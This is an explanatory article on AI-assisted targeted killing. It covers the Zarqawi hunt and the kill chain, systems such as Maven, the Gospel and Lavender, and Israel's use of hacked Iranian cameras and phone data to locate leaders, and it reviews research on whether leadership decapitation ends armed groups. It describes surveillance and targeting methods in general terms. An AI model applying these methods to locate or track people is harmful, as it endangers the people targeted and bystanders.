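# What decapitation strike research predicts about AI making targeted killing cheap

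## What is a decapitation strike, and why has finding the target been the hard part?

A decapitation strike is a military attack meant to kill the leader or top leadership of an armed group or a state. In nuclear strategy, the term means a surprise first attack on an enemy's rulers and command posts, in the hope that nobody will be left to order retaliation. In conventional war, it covers anything from a commando raid to a bomb on a single house. Israel and the United States opened their war on Iran on 28 February 2026 with air strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the defence minister, and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards.

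In the years before that war, finding the target was usually harder than striking it. An attacker had to learn where one person would be and stay sure of it long enough to act, which took informants, aircraft and many analysts. Artificial intelligence now does part of that work. Political scientists have spent about two decades measuring what happened to armed groups after their leaders died or went to prison. Their findings are the natural starting point for asking what happens when such killings become cheap, although nearly all of them come from a time when such killings were expensive.

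### Four overlapping terms

Leadership decapitation means killing or capturing one or more leaders of an armed group or state. The political scientist Jenna Jordan counts arrests as well as killings in *Leadership Decapitation*, so a police operation that imprisons a guerrilla chief belongs in the same data as a missile strike that kills one.

Targeted killing is the deliberate killing of a selected individual who is not in custody. The legal scholar Philip Alston points out in *Using International Law to Combat Unlawful Targeted Killings* that international law has no recognised definition, but his working definition similarly covers premeditated lethal force against a specific person whom the attacker does not physically hold. The target can hold any rank. Most American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia hit lower-level operatives, according to Jordan, and killing a courier or a bomb-maker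 is not decapitation. The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, by contrast, was a targeted killing, a decapitation strike and a case of leadership decapitation.

The word "assassination" is harder to use neutrally because it implies that the killing was illegal. Executive Order 12333 forbids anyone working for the US government to engage in assassination but does not define it. The Congressional Research Service's *Assassination Ban and E.O. 12333* (2002) treats it as the intentional killing of a targeted individual for political purposes. The U.S. Department of the Army's *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989), written by Army lawyers, is more precise. It classes the political murder of a foreign official or private citizen in peacetime as unlawful assassination. In war, it considers enemy combatants lawful targets at any time and place, so the American fighters that shot down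 Admiral Yamamoto's aircraft in 1943 did not assassinate him. It also exempts peacetime force against people who pose an immediate threat to Americans or to national security, which leaves a government considerable discretion.

In a footnote to the same memorandum, the lawyers wrote that a civilian head of state who commands the armed forces may be a lawful target, but that governments had generally limited such attacks "as a matter of comity", meaning courtesy between states. This custom offers little protection because it can lapse without any change in the law. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Iraq. Agnès Callamard (2020), in *Use of armed drones for targeted killings*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council, called it the first time a state's armed drone had targeted a high-level official of a foreign state in a third country.

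### The kill chain: how the United States found Zarqawi

Air forces divide a strike into six steps, known as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means getting a lead on the person, fixing means working out their location, and tracking means keeping that location up to date. Targeting means choosing the weapon and getting approval, engaging is the attack, and assessing is checking the result. The list grew out of a prediction made in 1996 by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff. He expected that by about 2025 it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

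Much of the effort to kill Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda in Iraq, went into finding him. Lieutenant General David Deptula used the killing as his example of the six steps in *ISR*, a slide briefing on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and one of his slides reads, "Find/Fix is the biggest challenge."

American and Iraqi forces had been hunting Zarqawi for three years. The Associated Press reported in June 2006 that Iraqi forces had once captured him and let him go without realising who he was. The month before his death, he had reportedly leapt from a moving truck and escaped while a Predator drone filmed him. The Christian Science Monitor's *A long trail to finding Zarqawi* reported that a strike in June 2004 may have caught him at the door of a building, but officers could never establish that the man thrown back by the blast was Zarqawi. Tips were plentiful. Michael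 O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution told the same newspaper that officials had been talking of 4,000 "actionable" tips a day, and that it was about time one proved reliable enough to act on.

The Defense Media Network's *JSOC and the Hunt for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi* dates the breakthrough to 18 May 2006, when a report on a prisoner's interrogation gave the Baghdad address of Zarqawi's spiritual adviser, Abd al-Rahman, and the detail that he visited Zarqawi every seven to ten days. Drones then watched the adviser's home around the clock. Commanders came under growing pressure to seize him but chose to wait. On 7 June Abd al-Rahman drove north out of Baghdad, switched to a truck at the roadside and then to a white pickup in Baqubah, and arrived at a house near the town of Hibhib. Shortly after 5 p.m. a heavyset man in black walked out, checked the road and went back in. General Stanley McChrystal,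 who commanded the hunt, judged that this was Zarqawi.

Delivering the bombs took about an hour, even without good planning. The two F-16s sent to the house had been looking for roadside explosives, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Zarqawi air strike shows aerial flexibility, general says*. One was refuelling when the order came. The other flew over the house without bombing it because the controller had worded the order wrongly. It dropped its first bomb at 6:11 and a second minutes later. Ground troops took Zarqawi from an Iraqi ambulance, and he died soon afterwards. Iraqi police had also found the bodies of his adviser and four others, including a woman and a child, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) reported from the military's briefing.

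The final search ran for twenty days and the attack for roughly one hour. Michael Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008), three officers writing about the special operations task forces in *Employing ISR*, put the surveillance behind the strike at more than 600 hours, equivalent to one aircraft watching continuously for twenty-five days. They explain that so much was necessary because each source of intelligence has limits. A drone's camera has a narrow field of view, which makes it good for following someone but nearly useless for searching a city, so it needs a starting point from an informant, a detainee or an intercepted call. An intercept can locate a phone without showing who holds it, video can follow a man without identifying him, and an informant may know a man's intentions but not his whereabouts.

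They recommended putting three round-the-clock drone patrols over one set of targets in the last phases of a hunt. During the Iraq war, the US military's news service DVIDS reported that the Air Force was running 24 such patrols with its entire fleet of 76 Predators, so three would have been an eighth of the total.

People were scarcer still. In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), Lance Menthe and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, calculated that a single patrol took up to 192 airmen, allowing for shifts and leave. Thirteen were pilots, 30 analysed video and 23 analysed intercepted signals. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained to an intelligence conference that analysts sat for hours in front of "Death TV" waiting for one target to move, The Washington Times (2010) reported. He said he needed 19 analysts to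 process the video from one Predator and expected to need 2,000 for one with the next generation of sensors. RAND estimated that without better automation the Air Force would have needed 110,000 more people to keep up, according to *Focusing ISR* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

This watching, sorting and cross-checking is the work AI systems can most easily take over. The prisoner's tip would be harder to replace. Better software might have picked the adviser out of existing records sooner, but someone still had to connect him to Zarqawi.

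### Known people and suspicious patterns

The strike at Hibhib was a personality strike, an attack on a person whose identity the attacker knows or believes it knows. A signature strike targets unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern linked to militants. Callamard's examples of such patterns are making bombs and carrying weapons, along with data such as sex and age. She treats the two kinds of strike together, although "targeted killing" is an awkward term for signature strikes because the attacker has selected a profile and not an individual.

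A signature strike appeals to attackers because it lets them skip the step that took the most effort in the Zarqawi hunt, which was working out who the man in black was. It also carries a higher risk of killing someone who only resembles a target. The two kinds of strike are less distinct than their names suggest, however. Both rely on informers and analysts, and on information that Callamard describes as commonly convoluted and speculative. McChrystal's identification combined a name with a pattern: the adviser's visiting habits, the changes of vehicle, and a man's build.

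### Three costs

Technology does not affect every part of a targeted killing equally. A government needs money, analyst time and access to find, identify and track one person. It also has to pay for the weapon and its delivery, and weigh the domestic opposition, diplomatic damage and retaliation it expects.

Armed drones mainly made it easier to strike a target who had been found. Callamard argues that they make killing someone cheaper than locating and arresting them. This is true of the arrest, which puts soldiers or police at risk, but a missile strike also requires locating the person. AI mainly helps with that search.

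The political consequences of a strike depend on the target. American planners class some targets as "sensitive", including those where a strike "may have adverse political ramifications", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Killing other targets may help a government politically. Crowds celebrated outside the White House after bin Laden's death, and Callamard lists political gain among the attractions of drones, since a government can kill a famous enemy without losing any of its own people.

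In the simplest version, a government orders a strike when the value it places on the death, V, exceeds the sum of the search, delivery and political costs: V > S + D + P. To use invented numbers, a militant commander's death might be worth 100 to the government, while killing him costs 70 in search, 5 in delivery and 40 in politics, for a total of 115. The government leaves him alone. If the search cost halves, the total falls to 80 and the strike goes ahead. This is a marginal strike, one that becomes worth ordering only because the cost has fallen. A head of state's death might be worth 300, with costs of 100 for search, 10 for delivery and 400 for politics. Even if the search were free, the total would be 410, so the government still wouldn't order the strike.

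The sum leaves out the chance of missing, and it treats the three costs as independent when they affect each other. A careless search kills the wrong people, which raises the political cost. Civilian deaths also make local people less willing to provide intelligence, as Callamard notes, so a cheap strike can make later searches more expensive.

### What counts as success

Whether Zarqawi's death worked depends on how success is measured. Patrick Johnston, in the Belfer Center's *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies* (2012), examined 90 campaigns against insurgents between 1975 and 2003. He asked whether the campaign ended soon after a leader was removed, whether the government won, how intense the violence was, including how many people died, and how many attacks the insurgents launched. Jordan studied 1,276 arrests and killings of terrorist leaders between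 1970 and 2016, and asked whether the group survived and whether its activity declined.

A strike can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. A war may end quickly because the government gave in, not because it won. A group may survive for years while doing very little. It may also attack more often after losing its leader, for revenge or to prove that it still can, even as its organisation decays. In Iraq, violence rose in the summer after Zarqawi's death in 2006 and eventually fell. His group survived, and its next leader, Abu Ayyub al-Masri, died in another American operation in April 2010. The 2006 strike was a failure if judged by attacks after three months, might be a success if judged by attacks after several years, and was a failure if judged by whether the group disappeared.

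### Why cause is hard to establish

Even with an agreed measure, a fall in violence after a leader's death does not show that the death caused it, because governments do not time their strikes at random. Johnston points out that they tend to target leaders when a campaign has stalled or when militants look especially dangerous. If the war then goes badly, the strike looks useless, though the war might have gone worse without it. The opposite bias can also occur, because a government that is already winning holds more ground, takes more prisoners and hears from more informants, and so finds more leaders. Its strikes will look effective even if they do not help it win.

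Flynn and colleagues describe the strike that killed Zarqawi as merely the most publicised of hundreds of successful operations against insurgent networks. If the killing in Iraq later declined, his death is only one possible explanation, alongside the other raids and the country's politics.

Researchers need to know how the same group would have fared had it kept its leader. Jordan's data contain only successful arrests and killings, so she compared the groups that lost leaders with groups that didn't, which may differ in other ways. Johnston instead compared successful attempts with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds.

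### From cheaper search to a forecast

A forecast about AI depends on several claims, each building on the last. First, AI must substantially cut the cost of finding targets in actual operations. Second, governments must use the savings to order strikes they would otherwise have forgone, rather than spend less on the same number. Third, those additional strikes must have effects like the ones scholars have measured. The forecast must also account for how the people under attack will respond. Commanders hide, groups prepare successors, and states may authorize subordinates in advance to retaliate.

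The result changes if any one link fails. If political consequences hold governments back, cheap search will add few strikes. If the additional targets are minor figures, many more killings may barely affect the war. The link between the use of strikes and their effect has the most statistical evidence, but that evidence fits cheap targeting least well because the leaders in the data were mostly worth an expensive search and mostly led non-state groups.

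## How much cheaper has AI made finding and striking a person?

AI has made it far cheaper to sort through intelligence, and has probably made it cheaper to find a particular person, though by much less. The published figures measure the staff in a command post, the targets on a list or the sites bombed in a day, and none measures the cost of finding one named person. The gains range from about tenfold to several hundredfold, but they mostly concern buildings, vehicles and junior fighters, which are easier to find than a leader in hiding.

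### What the software does

The best-documented system comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the project's best-known product puts intelligence on a single map where an officer can pick out a target, compare the available weapons, order the strike and watch the result. Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve.

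Maven's oldest function is computer vision, which finds objects such as vehicles and people in drone or satellite footage and draws a yellow box around each one. It does much of the screen-watching that General Cartwright called "Death TV". In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. But computer vision of this kind detects types of objects and does not identify particular people. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The strike that followed killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim.

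To identify a person rather than an object, software has to link records. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, illustrates this with a fictional case built from tools that armies already use. In it, software matches a phone's SIM card to its registered owner, maps the people he calls and follows online, and looks for him on city cameras. The people hunting Zarqawi linked records by hand, which was slow largely because the data sat in separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. By 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had a version of Maven Smart System that drew on 179 data sources.

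With enough records about a person, software can also identify his habits, which intelligence officers call a "pattern of life". If Zarqawi's adviser had left enough traces in phone or camera records, a program could have worked out how often he visited Zarqawi. The Americans had to learn this from a prisoner.

Other programs rank people. Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, scored individuals from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, according to Fortune (2024), which summarised an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. Analysts can use the scores to decide where to look first, and officers can lengthen the list just by lowering the score that counts as suspicious.

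Large language models, the newest addition, translate messages, summarise reports, answer plain-language questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first in Maven Smart System. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An unnamed official at the agency that produces Maven's vision models said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together that would be a fiftyfold gain, but the official did not explain how either number was calculated.

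### What the throughput figures count

The most quoted figure is that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven Smart System matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff who handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

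This is the best public evidence that AI saves labour, and a hundredfold cut is hard to dismiss. But Probasco leaves out the technical details because the system is in use, so readers cannot tell what "performance" meant. Sensors and communications also improved in the twenty years between the two cells, which could account for some of the cut. The corps was also firing at practice targets, whereas a person being hunted may change trucks and sleep in a different house each night.

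The Army's next goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions to dismiss a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI could turn processes lasting hours or days "into seconds", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, says this appears to confirm that the military has reached the goal, but the quoted remark doesn't give a number of decisions. The United States struck just over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about 42 an hour.

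The Gospel, which began as a project of Israel's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, recommends targets such as rocket launchers and command posts to a human analyst. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel 2023) reports an estimate from Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who has worked on targeting for the Israeli government. He said 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. By his figures, the systems are at least 50 times faster.

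Aviv Kochavi, the former Israeli chief of staff, gave two other ratios. JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* reported that he said in November 2022 that the military now produced as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, a twelvefold gain. Van der Hoeven's *AI picks targets in Gaza war* quotes a later statement in which he compared 50 targets a year with 100 in a single day. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold gain, but it compares one wartime day with a yearly average. He added that the military attacked only half of the 100.

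Some of the increase must also be the work of people rather than software. The Israeli air force used to run out of targets a few weeks into a war, so in 2019 the government announced a directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build up a stock in advance, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI. RUSI also doubts that the Gospel produces finished targets. It thinks the software more likely finds patterns that people then use to build targets, with cross-checks that take up part of the time saved.

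The Israeli military's Lavender system reportedly listed up to 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military said Lavender cross-references intelligence sources and is "not a list of confirmed military operatives", according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Either way, the figure is a count of names, and an attacker also needs locations. The +972 investigation described a separate system, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when a listed person came home, according to The Conversation. That is an easy way to locate a junior fighter who sleeps at home, but it would not have found Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, who spent years in underground bunkers.

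### Why targets per day are not leaders found

In 2026 the United States struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to make this possible (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, the United States had never made precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history.

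Very few of those targets were leaders. Ynet (2026) reported that by 20 March American and Israeli forces had struck more than 15,000 targets and killed over 50 senior Iranian officials, or about one official for every 300 targets. By the end of the month the Israeli military counted more than 250 officials killed, presumably using a broader definition of "senior". Even that would be no more than one for every 60 targets. From the start, the two allies had treated targeting the leaders as a separate mission and given it to Israel.

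Missile batteries and bases stay where they are, so planners can list them years before a war. The number they can hit in a day depends mostly on aircraft, bombs and planning. Some of the AI used in the Iran war helped with this planning, which speeds up a campaign but doesn't locate people. An Israeli colonel credited a system called LOCHEM with helping to set priorities and organise waves of strikes, according to All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*.

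Gaza shows a similar gap between producing targets and striking them. In the 2021 war, Israel struck 1,500 targets, about 200 of which came from the Gospel. From October to mid-December 2023, it struck more than 22,000. According to Brumfiel, the daily rate was more than double that of 2021, which is still far below a fiftyfold increase.

Average cost per target can also mislead because it combines two different kinds of search. An army that adds thousands of easy targets to its list will see the average fall sharply, even if its most wanted man is as hard to find as ever. If software misses one rocket launcher in five, an air force can still bomb the rest, but no other target can substitute for a supreme leader, so a search that misses him has failed. His location can also be out of date within the hour, while a list of buildings may stay useful for months.

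### How Israel found Iran's leaders

The Iran campaign offers more direct evidence, because Israel used AI there to look for named leaders. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, officials described a new, classified platform that searched huge amounts of stolen data for clues to where Iran's leaders were and how they behaved.

Israel first had to get the data. About five years before the war, after Israel and Iran had traded cyberattacks, Unit 8200 began a broad effort to break into Iran's digital systems. "Everything that can be breached we tried to breach," a senior officer said. The unit got into street cameras, payment platforms, phone networks and the databases where Iranian security forces listed fallback sites for their leaders. Iran had routed its internet traffic through central hubs so that it could cut off citizens'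 access, which inadvertently let anyone who broke into the hubs get at the messages of guards, advisers and relatives. Meanwhile, the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, recruited insiders.

Much of the surveillance focused on the people around the leaders. One hacked camera showed where bodyguards parked near the supreme leader's compound, according to *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), a Financial Times investigation reprinted by The News International. Algorithms added the guards' addresses, shifts and routes to work, and the names of the officials they protected. Analysts also used social network analysis, a mathematical way to find the most connected or influential people in a group, to identify decision-makers whose titles did not reveal their importance. A senior Israeli defence official confirmed to NPR (2026) that hacked traffic cameras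 helped locate Khamenei, but NPR could not confirm that Israel had combined the footage with billions of other data points.

Israeli officials call the platform one of the most consequential espionage advances of the past decade. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist who once served in Unit 8200, said AI let Israel use data that was "always available but was previously impossible to process". Tracking one person used to require repeated visual checks, but the Financial Times's sources said algorithms had automated the work. In June 2025 Israel adjusted a strike on the missile commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh as he moved from his office to a nearby apartment.

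These accounts come largely from current and former officials, many of them anonymous, who have reason to exaggerate how much Israeli intelligence can see. According to these accounts, spies, hacking and Iranian mistakes also helped, and outsiders can't tell how much the AI added. But it is plausible that, as Zimmt describes, the software made it possible to use data that human analysts would have left unread, and this fits what Maven does.

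Khamenei is a poor test of how much cheaper it has become to find someone in hiding, because he did not live in hiding. For much of the previous year, Israeli intelligence had watched him and his closest advisers gather almost every week. On 28 February, intercepted signals showed that their meeting was on schedule, and the Americans had firmer evidence from a human source. Khamenei was above ground when the missiles arrived. According to one person the Financial Times interviewed, Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either of his two bunkers. Weeks later, senior Israeli officials were still amazed that the meeting had taken place.

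### What cheap prediction leaves expensive

In general, we should expect AI to make some parts of the search cheaper but not others. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) describes modern AI as a cheaper way to make statistical predictions. A prediction uses known information to estimate something unknown, such as which of ten phones belongs to a courier. Prediction is one of four parts of a decision, along with data, judgment about what matters, and action. In an example from Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, in The National Interest, a machine can predict rain from past weather, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

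When AI makes prediction easier, the data and judgment that prediction depends on become more valuable, much as cheaper cars made roads more valuable. Companies such as Amazon and FedEx profit from AI because they have plenty of good data and know what they want to predict. Armies often have neither enough good data nor a clear idea of what to predict. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that adopt AI to become more complicated, and their enemies to attack the data and judgment those armies rely on.

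Both expectations have some support. When CSET studied how similar software might help with ammunition supply and air planning, it found that the main obstacle was the data, which sat in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit had designed for itself. Iran tried to limit the data Israel could collect by restricting its own security guards' use of mobile phones. Israeli officials said this set them back only temporarily, because the guards looked at their phones as soon as their shifts ended.

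Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about judgment has held up less well than their argument about data. They wrote before armies had capable language models, and RUSI's list of what AI now does in targeting includes proposing courses of action, ranking them and estimating civilian harm. Those tasks involve judgment as well as prediction. But better models still need data, and there is very little about a man who carries no phone, avoids cameras and trusts only people who keep quiet.

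Targeted killing can still require years of intelligence work and human agents who risk their lives. Nasrallah's death in September 2024 followed a decade of intelligence collection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *David Barnea shares Mossad role in Nasrallah assassination, Iran war details*. The Mossad's Lebanese agents walked into districts under Israeli bombardment to plant devices that guided the attack, and risked being killed by the bombs or captured by Hezbollah. The air force then dropped 85 bombs on the bunker.

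Network access takes years to win and can disappear when the other side changes a password or bans a phone. But breaking into a capital's cameras costs about the same whether the attacker is looking for one official or two hundred, so each additional official is cheap to find. This may be the most important saving in the Iran case, where Israel spent heavily to get in and AI then let it search the same data for one person after another.

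Control of the air is expensive too, and AI targeting software does not provide it. Israeli aircraft have missiles that can hit something the size of a dining table from more than 1,000 kilometres away, which helps in a surprise opening attack. But to hunt the survivors for weeks, Israel relied on drones that circled over Iran constantly, and it could keep them there only because it had crippled Iran's air defences.

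Last, the attacker has to confirm that the right person is there. For a target like Khamenei, Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm with high certainty where he is and who is with him. Without that confirmation, a precise strike can hit an empty room. In early March Israel destroyed a building in Qom where it had expected dozens of members of the clerical assembly that chooses the supreme leader, but they had met online. An Israeli official said afterwards that the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill them.

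These remaining costs limit the total saving, however good the software gets. If data processing makes up a share p of the cost of a search, and AI makes that part k times cheaper, the search costs 1 − p + p/k of what it did before. If processing is half the cost (an invented figure), Kochavi's twelvefold gain brings the search down to 54 percent of its old cost, and his 730-fold gain brings it down to 50 percent. The total saving therefore depends mostly on p, which no government has published, and hardly at all on which of the disputed ratios is right.

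Drone patrols give a rough indication of how much labour AI could save. RAND counted 192 airmen behind a single patrol, of whom 53 analysed video or intercepted signals. Software that replaced all 53 would have cut the crew by 28 percent. The share is surely higher in a search built on hacked cameras and phone records, where data arrives faster than anyone could read it.

### Who gets the saving

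So far the United States and Israel benefit most, because they have the software, the stolen data and the aircraft. Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said a shortage of secure computing power was now one of the department's biggest problems, because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion program in the 2027 budget.

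American allies are buying similar tools. NATO signed a contract for its own version of Maven Smart System in March 2025, and in December Britain awarded Palantir a three-year contract worth $325 million for military data analysis. Ukraine also received a version of the software, but without the most sensitive information or the most advanced features, and according to Vision of Humanity it did not provide precise targeting data. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument would predict this, since it implies that software is easier to share than the data its owners protect.

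Russia and China are also working on AI targeting, but most of the public evidence concerns systems that recognise equipment. Russia's Lancet attack drones, for example, carry a module that identifies objects in camera images. Robert Ashley, a former head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Brumfiel that off-the-shelf vision software can be adapted to look for a tank or an anti-aircraft gun. Finding a minister in a foreign capital also requires the kind of access Israel had in Tehran. Russia and China may have that access somewhere, but they have not shown it in a campaign like Israel's.

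A government hunting someone on its own territory already controls the cameras, phone records and payment data that Israel spent years stealing. If access to such data is the largest cost, some of the biggest savings should go to states fighting insurgents or pursuing opponents at home, including states that are bad at spying abroad.

Iran shows how a state without such access searches for people abroad. In July 2026, Israel accused Iran's intelligence ministry of using criminal middlemen to recruit foreign operatives, who would gather information and carry out killings inside Israel (Eichner, 2026, *Mossad exposes Iran’s plot to infiltrate hit squads and assassinate Israeli leaders*). Israeli prosecutors had earlier said that Iran bribed Israeli citizens to map a leading politician's jogging route. If the accusations are true, Iran was still paying people to track targets, which Israel did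 with software and hacked cameras.

Armed groups have saved money mainly on the strike itself, rather than on finding the target. Ten groups had drone weapons in 2010, and 469 used drones in attacks in 2025, according to figures from the conflict monitor ACLED cited by Vision of Humanity. An al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali and Burkina Faso has carried out at least 69 drone strikes since 2023. A cheap drone can reach an army base or a politician who keeps to a published schedule, but the group still needs an informer to find a general who moves every night.

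## Does killing a leader weaken or end an armed group?

Losing its top leader probably makes an armed group more likely to collapse, especially if the group is young, but most groups carry on for years afterwards. Political scientists disagree about how large the effect is, and some doubt that it exists on average. Jenna Jordan argued in 2009 that groups usually survive the loss of a leader and sometimes become more dangerous. Bryan Price and Patrick Johnston both challenged her in *International Security* in 2012. The size of the effect helps determine what a government would gain from using AI to find such leaders more cheaply.

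### Jordan: groups often outlive their leaders

Jordan first collected 298 arrests and killings of terrorist leaders between 1945 and 2004. She counted a case as a success only if the group then stayed inactive for two years, according to the University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. Because terrorist groups often collapse on their own, she also compared groups that had lost leaders with groups that had not. After the 2011 raid on bin Laden's house, she reported in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al Qaida survive bin Ladin's death* that 53 percent of the groups that lost a leader had collapsed, compared with 70 percent of the others. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that governments would have done better not to target the leaders.

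The results varied with a group's age, size and type. Groups less than ten years old were the most likely to collapse after losing a leader, while groups more than forty years old always survived. Groups with fewer than 100 members were vulnerable, but groups with more than 500 collapsed less often after losing a leader than groups of that size that hadn't lost one. Religious and separatist groups collapsed less often than ideological ones, which in Jordan's classification included Marxists, fascists and white supremacists.

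Jordan attributes this resilience to bureaucracy, popular support and ideology. A bureaucratic group has rules and a chain of command, so a deputy can take over quickly. Popular support provides recruits, money and places to hide. Religious and separatist ideas are usually already common in the surrounding community, so people keep believing them whoever leads the group, whereas they may abandon a doctrine that one man invented after he dies.

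Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, had all of these advantages. Israel killed its founder, Ahmed Yassin, and his successor, Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, in 2004. Jordan thinks killing Hamas's leaders may have made its attacks less deadly, but the number of attacks rose over time, and public anger at the killings added to its support. Hamas won the Palestinian legislative elections in 2006.

In her 2019 book, which used more than four times as many cases, Jordan reached the milder conclusion that losing a leader had no statistically significant effect on how long a group lasted. But the most active groups carried out more attacks after losing a leader. Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as others to renew their attacks within a year of such a loss, according to a review of Jordan's book in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. Jordan also found that a group was more likely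 to stop its activity after losing its top leader than after losing another senior figure.

The early comparison of 53 and 70 percent has a serious weakness because a group has to survive for a while before anyone can catch its leader. A group that sets off two bombs and dissolves within months will almost certainly count as one that collapsed with its leader in place, because the police had little time to find him. They have far more chances to catch the leader of a group that fights for thirty years. Even if removing leaders had no effect, the groups that never lost one would include more of the short-lived groups, which would raise their collapse rate.

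### Price: groups die sooner

The databases Price used for *Targeting Top Terrorists* included minor groups such as the Autonomous Decorators, a German group whose only recorded attack was to throw bags of paint at the interior ministry. He excluded most such groups by requiring at least four attacks, one of them fatal, unless a major government had put the group on its terrorism list. His final sample had 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008, with 204 cases in which the state killed or imprisoned a top leader.

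He also used a survival model, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live with and without a treatment. The model estimates a hazard, roughly the chance that a surviving group will end in the coming year. A group counts as having lost its leader only from the year that happened. Its earlier years count as years with a leader in place, so a long-lived group no longer distorts the result just by being long-lived.

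Price found that groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that hadn't, depending on whether the damage is assumed to last one year, two years, or the rest of the group's life. Even with ratios this large, a group can still probably survive the year. If it has a 5 percent chance of ending in a given year (an invented figure), quadrupling its hazard raises that chance to about 19 percent. In Price's data, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years.

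The effect also shrinks as a group ages. In the version of the model that allows for this, losing a leader multiplies a group's hazard of ending by e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is the group's age in years, starting at zero. Losing a leader in the first year makes a group about 8.8 times as likely to end. The multiplier falls to 8.1 in the second year and 4.2 after ten years. Price says the loss may have no effect once a group is about twenty years old. His formula still gives a doubling at that age and reaches zero effect only at about thirty, so he presumably means that the estimate at twenty is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

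Price argues that terrorist groups depend on their leaders more than most organisations do because they are violent, secret and held together by beliefs. Secrecy discourages leaders from writing down how the group works, and fear of a coup discourages them from training a deputy. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, prepared none of the lieutenants around him to take over. Drug cartels are also violent and secret, but the money attracts new bosses. A leaked 2010 US customs report concluded that removing important cartel leaders had made no difference to the drug trade.

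Jordan was not persuaded by this theory. In *Article Review 15* (2012), she pointed out that many groups do write things down. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, for example, kept bureaucratic records despite the danger that its enemies would find them. She also objected that if every terrorist group is violent, secret and held together by beliefs, these traits can't explain why only some groups survive the loss of a leader.

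Her more damaging objection is that if 70 percent of the groups lasted more than two years after losing their leaders, something else may have ended them. When a group collapses ten years after its leader's arrest, many other events in that time could explain the collapse. Price anticipates this objection and argues that a two-year deadline is too strict, like judging chemotherapy by how the patient feels in the first weeks. That is a fair reason to wait longer, but it doesn't show that the arrest caused the collapse.

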